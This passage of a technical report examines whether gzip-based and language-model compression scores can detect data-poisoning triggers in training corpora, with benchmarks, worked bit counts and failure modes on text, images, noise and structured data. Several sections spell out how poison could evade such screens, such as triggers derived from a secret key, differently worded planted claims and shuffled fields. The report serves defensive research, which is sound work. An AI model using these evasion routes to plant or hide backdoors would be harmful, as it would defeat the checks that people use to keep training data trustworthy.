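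If gzip's window contains another poisoned document, gzip can encode the trigger as a reference to that document's copy. This saves at least 133 bits, so the new document takes about 41 bits fewer than a clean one. Whether the trigger raises or lowers the conditional code length therefore depends on whether gzip has recently processed a copy.

The saving C(x) − Δ(x) does not have this problem. It compares each document with its own size when compressed alone, so a repeated trigger always raises it. But clean documents also save bits when they share words. The blog bazingagin gives an example with three sentences of at most 64 characters. A sentence about a flying robot and one about a gold medal each compress to 72 bytes. When each is joined to a third sentence, also about a flying robot, the pairs compress to 122 and 130 bytes respectively. The shared subject saved 8 bytes, or 64 bits, almost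 half the 133 bits saved by the trigger. Longer documents about the same event, or with the same legal notice at the end, could easily save more than the trigger does.

About 32 documents fit in gzip's 32 KB window. If poisoned documents are scattered at random and make up a share p of the corpus, the probability that at least one of the previous 32 documents is poisoned is 1 − (1 − p)^32, or about 56% at a poison rate of 2.5% and 3% at 0.1%. At 0.00016%, the share of tokens in the largest experiment of Souly and colleagues, it would be about 1 in 20,000.

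A longer window improves these odds. To reach a probability of one half, the window has to hold about 700 documents (0.7 MB) at a poison rate of 0.1%, and about 430,000 documents (430 MB) at 0.00016%. The xz program can use a 430 MB window, but it took 58 times gzip's computing time in Mahoney's benchmark. Each reference also saves a little less, because specifying one position among a billion takes about 30 bits, compared with 15 for gzip's window. The more serious drawback is that clean documents also compress better with a longer window, because it contains more of the text they share with other documents, such as quotations, licences and navigation menus.

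Computing the NCD of every pair avoids the window limit, since two such documents always fit in the window. The shared trigger lowers the NCD of two poisoned documents by about 0.04 (133 bits out of 3,472). The screen would have to find those few pairs among all the clean pairs that have a low NCD because they share a subject.

### Evidence from malware and text

Malware classification provides some of the best evidence that these scores carry information. Hurwitz and colleagues compared compression-based classifiers with three conventional methods (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour search) on AG News, which has four topics, and on Drebin, a collection of Android malware. The conventional methods used counts of words and word pairs for the news, and of four-byte sequences for the malware. The table gives the accuracy of the best compression-based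 and best conventional configurations.

| Training data | AG News, compression | AG News, conventional | Drebin, compression | Drebin, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample per class | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.396 | 0.181 |
| 5 per class | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.702 | 0.436 |
| 10 per class | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.766 | 0.540 |
| 1,000 in total | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.807 | 0.683 |
| Full set | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.936 | 0.852 |

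On news text the two approaches are about equal with little data, and the conventional one is slightly ahead with more. On malware, compression leads throughout, by 8 to 27 percentage points. The explanation offered is that good features for malware are scarce, whereas a Lempel-Ziv compressor automatically finds repeated byte strings of any length. (On images the results depend heavily on how one combines two samples before compressing them.)

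Plain gzip with NCD and a single nearest neighbour came within 0.013 of the best compression-based configuration on Drebin, but was 0.170 behind on AG News. Most of the best configurations in the table used conditional code length rather than NCD, and they needed far fewer compressions. On the full training sets, a query took 1.2 milliseconds for text and 282 milliseconds for malware. At those rates, a million samples would take about 20 minutes for text and 78 hours for malware.

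These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the best of many configurations, and all but those in the last row were measured on test sets of 300 articles or 100 malware samples. A larger problem for poison detection is that these classifiers had labelled examples of every class, while someone screening a corpus for an unknown attack has no examples of it.

### Spam filters and anomaly detection

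Spam filtering is closer to poison detection because spammers, like poisoners, change their texts to avoid detection. Bratko and colleagues trained one compression model on spam and another on legitimate email, then measured how much each new message added, per symbol, to the description length of each collection. They tested PPM and dynamic Markov compression, which predicts one bit at a time, on a public corpus of 92,189 messages. The filters scored messages in the order they arrived and learned the true label after each one. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, they missed between 1.2% and 1.8% of the spam, while six established filters missed between 2.6% and 6.9%.

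This method had also stood out in an independent evaluation. In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2006) reports a test of 53 filters from 17 organisations on a total of 318,482 messages, and singles out compression models as particularly promising. He also co-authored the study by Bratko and colleagues.

Bratko and colleagues update their models while scoring a message, so a surprising string adds much less to the score when it recurs. They give the example of a machine-learning researcher who receives a legitimate email about drug discovery. The words "medicine" and "drugs" are unusual in his legitimate mail, but after their first appearance in the email they add little to the score. Gzip's references to earlier text have a similar effect. A trigger that an attacker repeats ten times in one document therefore does not raise a poison-screening score ten times as much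 as a single occurrence.

The models also worked well on the deliberate misspellings that spammers use to evade filters based on whole words. However, the task was easier than finding poison in a training corpus, because spam made up 57% of the messages and the filter had many labelled examples of it. PPM also keeps counts from all of its training text, so it isn't limited by a short window as gzip is.

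Anomaly detection comes closer to the case in which nobody has examples of the attack. Keogh, Lonardi and Ratanamahatana proposed a score for this in 2004, in *Towards Parameter-Free Data Mining*:

CDM(x, y) = C(xy) / [C(x) + C(y)].

CDM is about 0.5 for identical files and 1 for unrelated ones. It was reported to detect anomalies better than 51 other methods in a comparison on sequence data. Hurwitz and colleagues note that CDM and NCD share a general form but use different normalising terms, which helps explain why they give very similar results in experiments. Switching between such formulas is therefore unlikely to fix a screen that fails.

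### The dispute over the gzip text classifier

Jiang and colleagues produced the best-known and most disputed result in this field. They used gzip to compute the normalized compression distance between each test document and every training document, then predicted the label from the two nearest. Their 14-line program needed no training and reached an accuracy of 0.937 on AG News, compared with 0.944 for BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters. Gzip was more accurate than BERT on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training text, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

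These accuracies were calculated with a generous rule for ties. When the two nearest documents had different labels, the evaluation counted the prediction as correct if either label was right. In real use, the right label is not available, so the classifier has to pick one of the two without it. Sinai (2023), who wrote an independent implementation, credits Ken Schutte with raising the problem and adds that the original code hid the bias by mixing prediction with scoring.

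Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the results with ties broken at random. Mean accuracy over seven datasets fell from 0.820 to 0.730, or to 0.754 when only the nearest document was used. Gzip no longer beat BERT on news in any of the three African languages. On Kirundi news, for example, gzip's accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.807, below BERT's 0.879.

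In another dataset, of Filipino messages about dengue fever, the training and test data appeared to be identical, probably because of a loading error. The nearest neighbour of a test message was usually its own copy, so gzip scored 0.999 with one neighbour. Duplicates would also distort a search for shared triggers, because an exact copy lowers the NCD far more than a 20-byte trigger does.

In a reply on bazingagin, the first author describes the original figures as an upper bound rather than a bug, and points out that the paper's appendix mentions the choice. The first author also concedes that reporting only the maximum was unfair and calls the combination of gzip and nearest neighbours "overhyped". With random guesses and full training sets, gzip was best only on SogouNews, a set of Chinese news in Latin letters. The first author still claims an advantage on four of the five datasets with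 only five training samples per class. Opitz's figures do not support this for Kirundi, where he found 0.277 for gzip with random guesses and 0.350 with a single neighbour, against 0.386 for BERT.

The correction also changes which compression score looks better. Jiang and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour method with class code length, using 100 training samples per class. Nearest neighbours had higher accuracy on AG News (0.752 against 0.739), while class code length had higher accuracy on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries (0.880 against 0.852). But the ties inflated only the nearest-neighbour figures. With a single neighbour, Opitz found accuracies of 0.599 on AG News and 0.779 on DBpedia, both well below those of class code length. The comparison is rough because the test samples differed.

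With gzip, class code length reached an accuracy of only 0.745 on the full AG News training set, barely more than with 100 samples per class. This may be because gzip can use only the last 32 KB of each class. Hurwitz and colleagues report 0.906 for the same kind of score on the full set, which suggests that a different compressor or way of building the reference can remove much of this limit.

Opitz also tested whether compression was necessary. He compared documents by the share of words they have in common, ignoring case and removing some punctuation and all words of three letters or fewer. This distance was slightly more accurate than gzip on average (0.744 against 0.730) and much faster. On DBpedia with 100 samples per class, it took about 5 minutes, while gzip took almost 16 hours. However, *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) cites earlier work by Delany and Bridge in which a gzip-based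 distance was more accurate than distances based on word counts.

For poison detection, the word-based method is at least a baseline that a compression score should beat. It would retain a trigger phrase made of longer words, using a fraction of the computation. It would lose a trigger made of punctuation, capital letters or very short words, which gzip keeps because it works on the raw bytes.

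## Where do compressors mislead on structured and high-dimensional data?

Gzip works on raw bytes, so it treats two samples as similar only if they share strings. Samples with the same meaning for a model can share very few strings, and unrelated samples can share many because of their file format. A compression-based screen can therefore flag clean samples or pass poisoned ones, depending on the kind of data.

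### Images

Gzip processes an image as a single string of bytes. In MNIST, the set of handwritten digits used in the *BadNets* experiments, each image has 28 rows of 28 pixels, so a pixel and the one below it are 28 bytes apart. If a digit moves a few pixels sideways or down, its byte sequences stay intact and gzip can still match them. If the digit becomes slightly brighter, every byte in its strokes changes. Tilting the digit or thickening its strokes also breaks up most of the sequences. After these changes, gzip can match mainly the black background, which all ten digits share.

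In September 2026, Hurwitz and colleagues tested how the way two images are combined before compression affects accuracy on MNIST. With gzip, NCD, a single nearest neighbour and 1,000 training images, joining the images end to end gave an accuracy of 0.27, where guessing would give about 0.10. Adding them pixel by pixel instead, with no other change, raised accuracy to 0.85.

Adding images probably works because two images of the same digit cover much the same pixels, so their sum has only slightly more non-black pixels than either image. Adding a 1 to a 0 gives a busier image that compresses to more bytes. This depends on all digits having a similar size and position, as they do in MNIST. It also departs from the theory behind NCD. The sum doesn't determine the two images, so its compressed size is not an upper bound on the complexity of the pair.

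The table compares the best compression-based configuration with the best of three conventional classifiers that use the raw pixels.

| Training images | Compression | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per class | 0.434 | 0.432 |
| 5 per class | 0.656 | 0.684 |
| 10 per class | 0.733 | 0.755 |
| 1,000 in total | 0.886 | 0.891 |
| Full set | 0.385 | 0.969 |

The collapse in the last row comes from a change of method. NCD took 228 milliseconds per query with 1,000 training images, so it would take about 14 seconds with MNIST's full 60,000. Hurwitz and colleagues therefore used only class code length on the full set. They found that a compression dictionary built from thousands of summed digits represented a class no better than a single image did.

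An accuracy of 0.385 would make a screen for wrong labels almost useless. It would flag 61.5% of correctly labelled images, because another class gives them a shorter code. If the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across the other nine digits, the screen would also flag about 93% of wrongly labelled images. But if 1% of labels were wrong, only about 1.5% of the flagged images would be mislabelled.

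The PNG image format also uses DEFLATE, but it first applies a prediction filter to each row. The filter predicts each byte from its neighbours to the left, above or both, and stores the difference. Suppose a row of 28 grey levels rises from 60 to 114 in steps of 2. No string occurs twice, so DEFLATE's fixed code needs 224 bits for the 28 literals. Subtracting the left neighbour turns the row into 60 followed by 27 twos. The filtered row takes 38 bits, including a byte that identifies the filter.

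Filtering also removes differences in overall brightness. If one image is a copy of another made ten levels brighter, the left-neighbour differences are the same everywhere except in the first column. A screen that applied such filters would therefore raise fewer false alarms over lighting and smooth shading. Filters do not solve the problem of tilted or thicker strokes. They can also add new variation, because PNG programs choose a filter for each row, and changing one pixel may change that choice and therefore most of the row's bytes.

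Results on other images are mixed. *Image Similarity Using Sparse Representation and Compression Distance* (2012) reports that compression distances have rarely succeeded on images and that Lempel-Ziv compressors do not work well on them. But *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* (2013), which uses gzip to match textures for geological mapping, reports that Heidemann and Ritter found gzip was the best of several compressors for classifying textures. Textures repeat a small pattern many times, so they may contain more exact matches than handwritten digits do.

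The 2012 paper also describes CK-1, a method that turns two images into a two-frame video and measures its size after MPEG-1 compression. MPEG-1 looks for blocks that have moved between frames and does not need them to match exactly. But MPEG-1 is lossy, so it may discard a faint trigger and cause CK-1 to miss the poison.

### Noise

A photograph records random variation from the camera's sensor as well as the scene, and a lossless compressor must keep both. Suppose the two lowest bits of each pixel in a 256 × 256 greyscale photograph are pure noise. That noise takes up 131,072 bits, and no lossless compressor can shorten it on average. A trigger of 4 × 4 pixels takes at most 144 bits to specify, 16 for its position and 128 for its grey levels.

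The noise cancels in a comparison of compressed sizes only if it takes up the same number of bits in every photograph. If dimmer light gives one photograph 2.1 noisy bits per pixel instead of 2.0, its compressed size grows by about 6,550 bits, which is 45 times as much as the trigger could add. The lowest bits of an audio recording cause the same problem.

Noise also makes shared triggers harder to find. Two photographs of the same Post-it note contain different bytes, so gzip cannot encode one note as a reference to the other. This problem does not arise when the attacker pastes an identical pattern into finished image files and no later step resizes or recompresses them.

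Compressors can mislead even more on numerical features. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits, and often only the first two or three are meaningful. Nearly equal numbers may also have very different bytes. For example, 0.5 and the next smaller 32-bit number, about 0.49999997, differ in all four bytes. Rounding the features before compression would remove much of this variation, but it could also remove a small trigger.

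Cebrián Ramos (2007), in *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, tested how noise affects NCD. He randomly changed a growing share of the bytes in one file of each pair and fitted a curve to the change in distance. For Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and "The Fall of the House of Usher", NCD on the fitted curve rises by about 0.04 with 10% of the characters changed and by about 0.09 with 50%. In the earlier calculation for 1,000-byte documents, a shared 20-byte trigger lowered NCD by about 0.04. Poe's texts are longer, but the comparison suggests that moderate noise could cancel the effect of a trigger.

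Cebrián Ramos concludes that NCD is considerably resistant to noise. When he grouped texts by author, the groups deteriorated slowly as he added noise, though groups of DNA sequences deteriorated faster. Whole books share thousands of strings, so many shared strings survive the noise. A 20-byte trigger is only one shared string, and changing a single byte in the middle splits the match into two references.

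His results for photographs of faces were different. Changing every byte of one person's picture at random raised its NCD to another person's picture by only about 0.02, so by this measure two faces were almost as unrelated as a face and random bytes. This is probably because he used GIF files, which are already compressed and so contain few repeated strings. A screen should decode such files first, or it will miss most of what the images have in common.

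In all these cases, the main risk of noise is that poisoned data goes undetected. A screen that treats high compression ratios as suspicious would also wrongly flag grainy photographs and scanned text with many recognition errors.

### Hidden rules

Gzip cannot find the short programs that generate the decimal digits of π or the output of a pseudorandom generator. A compressor that uses only the fact that there are ten possible digits needs at least log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per digit, which is 42% of the eight bits each digit takes up as text. Gzip's compression ratio on the AG News articles was also 42%, so a long passage of such digits need not have an unusual ratio.

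Switching from gzip to a better compressor does not help with encrypted data. Without the key, no fast program can distinguish a secure cipher's output from random bits, and a compressor that regularly shortened that output could be used to distinguish them.

Web pages and code contain plenty of harmless data of this kind, including keys, password hashes and embedded files. These often appear in base64, which encodes every six bits as one of 64 characters. Random data in base64 compress to about 75% of their length, well above the 42% for news text, so a screen that flags high ratios would flag this harmless data too.

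An attacker could also evade a search for shared strings by generating the triggers with a hidden rule. For example, the trigger in each document could be a short code calculated from the document's text with a secret key. The triggers would all follow one rule, but no two would have more in common than random strings do, so gzip would miss the connection. A model might not be able to learn such a trigger, however.

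### Meaning

Compressors can miss that two texts have the same content when the texts use different alphabets. Cebrián Ramos points out that compressing two such versions of a text together saves nothing, so their NCD is 1. He gives the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Serbian, which can be written in Cyrillic or Latin letters. With the spaces and numbering removed, the two versions appear very dissimilar, although they contain the same words in the same order.

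Paraphrases within one language cause a milder version of this problem. "The firm cut its prices" and "The company made its products cheaper" describe much the same event, but the only strings of three or more characters they share are "The " and " its pr", neither of which conveys what happened. If an attacker plants the same false claim in hundreds of documents but words it differently each time, a score based on shared strings will probably miss it. A clean document that covers a familiar subject in unusual words has a high conditional code length and may cause a false alarm.

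Computer logs and formats such as JSON can also express the same meaning in different strings. Ojha (2025), in *GPT-2 as a Compression Preprocessor*, tried to fix this by using a small language model to rewrite files in a more regular form before compressing them with gzip. On 2.1 GB of real logs from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, this reduced gzip's output by 0.34%, from 295.7 MB to 294.7 MB. On synthetic logs of up to 614 KB, the reduction was between 0.8% and 3.4%. Even these gains are uncertain, because Ojha does not describe how to recover the original file from the rewritten one. If the rewriting lost information, the smaller size would partly reflect that loss.

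Before any rewriting, gzip reduced the same logs to 14% of their original size, presumably because each line repeats the same layout. In data like this, most matches come from the template rather than the content. A poisoned record that changes "deny" to "allow" still matches its clean neighbours almost everywhere, so it stands out less than a clean record with a rarely used field, and a screen is likely to miss it.

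### Format

The order of fields in a JSON record usually has no meaning, but it changes the compressed size. Suppose gzip has just processed this record:

{"user":"ana","role":"admin"}

Under DEFLATE's fixed code, an exact copy of a record takes 17 bits because one reference covers the whole record. If the second record lists the role field before the user field, gzip needs two references and three literals, which take 56 bits. An attacker who shuffles the fields could make related records harder to connect by compression, and clean data from a program with a different field order would look more unusual than it is.

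Character encoding also affects the compression ratio. Saving English text in UTF-16 instead of UTF-8 adds a zero byte to every letter, which doubles the file's length. The zeros are so predictable that the compressed size grows much less, so the ratio falls. If a corpus mixes the two encodings, a screen for low ratios will tend to flag the UTF-16 files.

Tokenised data raise a similar issue, because the compression ratio depends on how a program stores the token numbers. A random token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, like those in the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, carries 17.6 bits. Many programs store each token number as a 32-bit integer, and the best possible compression ratio for random tokens is then 0.55. If a program packs each number into 18 bits, the best possible ratio is 0.98. A detector that flags ratios above 0.8 would flag only the packed file, although the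 tokens are equally random in both.

Data length affects compression results even when the source of the data stays the same. Ojha's synthetic logs, which all follow one pattern, show this.

| Original size (bytes) | Gzip size (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18,742 | 3,359 | 17.9% |
| 73,838 | 11,511 | 15.6% |
| 259,326 | 39,790 | 15.3% |
| 614,458 | 91,931 | 15.0% |

Screening for high ratios would therefore tend to flag short samples, and screening for low ratios would tend to flag long ones, even if none were poisoned.

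In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted 10% of the characters from 80,000 samples, mostly of computer code, and compared gzip's output before and after. The output changed far more than the corresponding token sequences did, because Huffman codewords do not line up with byte boundaries and one extra bit shifts everything after it. They measured changes in the bytes, not in file size, so the result doesn't show that gzip's code lengths are unstable. It does suggest that two archives in a corpus may have few strings in common even when their contents are nearly identical. A search for shared triggers would miss the similarity unless it unpacked the archives first.

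The order of the samples affects any score that depends on earlier data. If a corpus lists all the pages of a website together, each page follows others with the same menus and legal notices, so its conditional code length is low. Shuffling the corpus raises that length without changing any page. The order matters less within a single pair of files. *Clustering by compression* reports only small differences between C(xy) and C(yx) for gzip and other compressors that process data as a stream.

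Rearranging the text inside a sample is more harmful. Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2025) progressively destroyed the structure of texts and grouped them with a compression-based method. On strongly structured datasets, the grouping got worse as they removed more structure. Cleaning steps that delete or reorder words could therefore weaken a compression score before screening begins.

### Objects longer than the window

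The NCD between a file and itself should be close to 0. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) defines a "normal" compressor partly by this property, in that two copies of a file must take no more space than one. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega, 2005) showed that common compressors fail this test once the files are too large for their windows or blocks.

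In his 2007 dissertation, Cebrián Ramos tested NCD on the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of 18 files that includes books, program code and a black-and-white picture. For each file, he computed the NCD between the first n bytes and an identical copy, for increasing values of n.

| Compressor | Maximum combined size of both files | NCD to itself below the limit | NCD to itself above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
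| gzip | 64 KB | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9, rising towards 1 |
| bzip2 | 900 KB | 0.2 to 0.3 | rising to as much as 0.9 |
| PPMZ (a version of PPM) | none | at most about 0.10 | no limit to exceed |

With gzip, a file's NCD to itself jumps at a file size of 32 KB instead of rising gradually. Every byte of the second copy lies exactly one file length after its match, so all the matches leave the window at once. Cebrián Ramos illustrates this with a simplified compressor and a seven-letter string, whose NCD to itself is 0.143 with a seven-byte window and 1 with a six-byte window.

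Below the limit, gzip's NCD still rises slowly because a reference covers at most 258 bytes. A second copy of a 30,000-byte file needs 117 references, which take about 380 bytes under the fixed code. If the file compresses to 32% of its length, which is gzip's average on this corpus, the NCD is 0.04.

When bzip2 compresses two copies of a file in one block, the second copy adds only about one bit per character, but this is enough to give identical files an NCD of 0.2 or more. If the copies fall into different blocks, that saving disappears. Bzip2's fast setting reduces the block size from 900 KB to 100 KB, while gzip's fast setting keeps the same window size.

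Other researchers have encountered the problem with real data. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* compares historical cases grouped by decade. The text for 1781–1790 had about 39,000 words, and its NCD to itself using gzip was 0.97458.

In a more extreme example, Ojha repeated a block of about 600 KB until the file reached 602 MB, or roughly 980 copies. Gzip reduced the single block to 15.0% of its size and the whole file to 14.8%. The repetition barely improved compression because the matching text in the previous copy was always far outside gzip's window.

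Gzip can miss a repeat even when it lies within the window. *Information Distance* (2012) reports that the NCD of mitochondrial DNA to itself was between 0.002 and 0.006 with PPMZ but between 0.5 and 1 with gzip. In mammals this DNA has only about 16,500 letters, so a second copy should fall within the window. The likely explanation is that gzip stops searching too early. DNA has four letters, so there are only 64 different three-letter strings, and each recurs about every 64 letters. At its default level, gzip checks at most 128 earlier occurrences, so it searches back only about 8,200 letters. The same paper found that gzip worked well for comparing books, because that comparison did not use the distance of a book to itself.

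In a poison screen, these limits cause both missed poison and false alarms. A search for close groups would miss two identical poisoned documents of 40 KB each. A search for outliers would flag long clean documents because their length gives them an NCD near 1 to every document.

PPMZ avoids the limit but is much slower. Another solution comes from malware analysis, where files are often large. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) cuts two files into chunks and rearranges them so that similar parts lie close together. Alternating the chunks works if both files have the same layout. If they don't, the program must first find which chunks are similar, and for scattered copies of a short trigger, that is the problem the screen has to solve.

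## How do the code lengths of learned models compare with gzip's?

Gzip shortens a text by replacing repeated strings and giving short codewords to frequent symbols. A language model has learned grammar, common phrases and facts from other texts, so it can also save bits on wording that is new to the document. On English prose, its code lengths are often about a third of gzip's. These shorter codes should make odd samples easier to spot, but a model trained on the suspect data may have learned the poison.

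### From probabilities to bits

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a lossless code. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece per possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the piece for the actual token, divides that piece in the same way for the next token, and so on. At the end it outputs a binary fraction inside the last interval.

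Suppose messages contain only the letters a and b, and the model always gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. To encode aab, the coder narrows the interval to 0–0.8, then to 0–0.64, then to the top fifth of that, 0.512–0.64. The bits 1001 represent the numbers from 0.5625 to 0.625, which all lie inside the final interval, so these bits identify the message to a receiver who knows it has three letters. The final interval's width is the product of the three letters' probabilities, 0.128, so the ideal code length is −log₂ 0.128, or 2.97 bits. The coder used 4 because of rounding, which happens once per message and adds less than two bits, however long the message is.

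The decoder repeats the encoder's divisions, so it needs exactly the same probabilities. Small differences in arithmetic between two graphics processors can make decoding fail. A poison screen never decodes the data, so it can skip the coder and add up −log₂ p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token.

Adding up the logarithms of the model's probabilities also avoids losses in the coder. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor built on a language model with 135 million parameters and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A coder that divides its interval into 65,536 steps has to reserve one step for each token, which uses up 75% of the steps and adds about 2 bits to the code length of each token. Increasing the number of steps to 16.8 million, with the same model, reduced the output for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from 1.86 to 1.36 bits per byte.

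A code length can also be converted into a probability. If appending a byte lengthens gzip's output by L bits, one can treat 2^(−L) as gzip's probability for that byte. Gzip and learned models can therefore be compared on the same scale, usually bits per byte of the original text.

### Three ways to charge for the model

The decoder needs the model as well as the encoded text. The simplest way to measure code length is to assume the decoder already has a pretrained model and count only the encoded text. A two-part code adds the size of the model, as in the MDL formula L(H) + L(D|H). In a prequential code, the encoder starts with an untrained model, encodes the first item, trains on it, encodes the second, and so on. The decoder trains an identical model on the items it has already decoded, so it needs the training program but not the trained model.

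A simple prequential model for a sequence of bits gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of bits so far and k is how many of them had the same value as the next bit. For the sequence 0010, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. Their product is 1/20, so the sequence takes 4.32 bits to encode. The single 1 takes 2 of those bits because it comes after two zeros.

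On Grünwald's sequence of 10,000 bits with 2,000 ones, the three accounts give similar results.

| Account | What it charges for | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, size not charged | the data | 7,219 |
| Two-part code | the data and the bias of the coin | 7,242 |
| Prequential code | the data, encoded while learning the bias | 7,226 |

For large language models, the code length differs greatly depending on whether the model's size is counted. Delétang and colleagues compared compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column gives the percentage points added by the model's size, at two bytes per parameter.

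| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Added by model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | about 0 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | about 0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | about 0 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,400 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,000 |

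Chinchilla learned mainly from text but compressed images and speech better than the formats designed for them. The paper's abstract gives it even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. If its weights are counted, the encoded gigabyte takes up 140 GB. When the text isn't cut into pieces, gzip reduces it to 32.3% of its original size. Chinchilla saves about 24 percentage points more, so it would have to compress some 580 GB of similar text before the extra savings matched the size of its weights.

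The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of images and speech. Gzip cannot expand data that much, because it can always store a block unchanged. A learned model has no such limit, so its code lengths separate data like its training data from other data much more sharply than gzip's do.

Delétang and colleagues did not use a prequential code, which trains the model during both encoding and decoding, because this takes a great deal of computation for models of this size. They cite Blier and Ollivier's finding that a prequential code compresses better than a two-part code when a network has very many parameters. The neural compressor nncp uses a prequential code. On the 152,000 bytes of *Alice*, it needs 3.96 bits per byte, more than gzip's 2.85, because it has barely begun to learn when the file ends. On 100 MB of Wikipedia, it needs about 1.19, compared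 with gzip's 2.92. An untrained network is therefore useless for scoring a single document, and would have to learn from the whole corpus as it compresses it.

Including a model's size in the code length doesn't change how one fixed model ranks samples, because the size adds the same amount to every sample. But the model may have stored a poisoned passage in its weights. If so, a code length that excludes the weights makes the passage look simple, although the information has only moved from the code into the weights.

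### Measured gaps and overlap with training data

Tacconelli compared compressors on two standard files and one document newer than his model. The figures are in bits per byte. For the language models, they exclude the weights, which are about 500 MB for Nacrith.

| Compressor | *Alice* (152 KB) | Wikipedia (100 MB) | Government report (334 KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.85 | 2.92 | 2.19 |
| xz | 2.55 | 1.99 | 1.74 |
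| CMIX (thousands of small models, no pretraining) | 1.63 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| ts_zip (169-million-parameter language model) | 1.14 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Nacrith | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Nacrith's model was almost certainly trained on *Alice* and Wikipedia, as Tacconelli acknowledges. The UK government report appeared in October 2025, a year after the model's release. Gzip's output for it is still three times as long as Nacrith's, about the same ratio as on the older files, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of the gap. But this is only one document, and some of its wording may come from earlier editions in the same series.

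Only part of the gain comes from the pretrained model. Nacrith also includes a simple statistical model that counts short token sequences in the file as it encodes them. When that model is confident, Nacrith uses its prediction alone. Adding this model reduced the code length for *Alice* from 1.34 to 0.94 bits per byte.

Larger models memorise more. In *Llamazip*, Dréano, Molloy and Murphy (2025) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to compress two famous novels and three texts published after the model's release.

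| Text | Older than the model? | gzip (bits per byte) | Llamazip (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | yes | 2.88 | 0.20 |
| *Frankenstein* | yes | 3.03 | 0.30 |
| Fan fiction novel | no | 2.90 | 2.16 |
| Academic book on video games | no | 2.80 | 2.05 |
| Academic book on Singapore | no | 2.84 | 2.02 |

Llamazip's advantage over gzip shrinks from a factor of 14 on *Alice* to about 1.4 on the new books. Part of the drop comes from its method, which stores every token the model's top prediction gets wrong and then compresses the result with gzip. A token the model ranked second takes as much space as one it gave almost no probability, so the figures for new text are well above the model's true code lengths. But on the two novels, the model must have predicted nearly every token correctly.

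Dréano and colleagues suggest a test for whether a model has seen a document. They compress the document once with the model at its best, and once with coarsely rounded weights and only the last 16 tokens as context. The second output was 12.5 times as large as the first for *Alice*, 8.7 times for *Frankenstein* and 1.2 times for the fan fiction. They call these results preliminary and cannot confirm that the novels were in the training data. The test might reveal poisoned passages that a model has memorised, but it would also flag well-known clean texts.

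A learned model can also do worse than gzip. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) compared the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with zlib, which uses DEFLATE as gzip does, on 100 MB samples in eight languages. These are some of their results, converted to bits per byte.

| Text | zlib | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
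| English Wikipedia | 2.92 | 2.24 |
| The same, with words swapped | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| The same, with each letter replaced by another | 2.92 | 5.07 |
| Spanish | 2.98 | 2.84 |
| French | 2.18 | 2.58 |
| Arabic | 1.72 | 2.57 |
| Hindi | 1.31 | 2.58 |

The model compressed text worse than zlib in five of the seven languages other than English. These figures overstate the model's code lengths, because Haddadi and Teahan rounded its weights to 4 bits and encoded the rank of each correct token with bzip2 instead of using the model's probabilities. The deficit on Hindi and Arabic is still large enough to suggest that a screen based on an English-centred model would flag many clean documents in other languages.

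Replacing each letter with a fixed substitute shows the difference between the two kinds of code most clearly. The new text repeats strings exactly where the original did, so DEFLATE encodes it in the same number of bits. The model's code length more than doubles, because the words no longer match those in its training data. Poison written in a simple cipher would therefore show up in a learned model's code length but not in gzip's compression ratio.

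### Why better compression does not make NCD more accurate

Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, tested whether these shorter codes improve NCD, one of the scores built from compressed sizes. They replaced gzip with the language model in ts_zip and classified texts by their nearest neighbours, using 5 to 100 labelled examples per class. For each setting they ran five trials with 100 test texts.

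| Dataset | gzip's compression ratio | Language model's ratio | Language model's accuracy compared with gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.785 | 0.248 | higher |
| 20News | 0.593 | 0.204 | about the same |
| DBpedia | 0.824 | 0.248 | lower |

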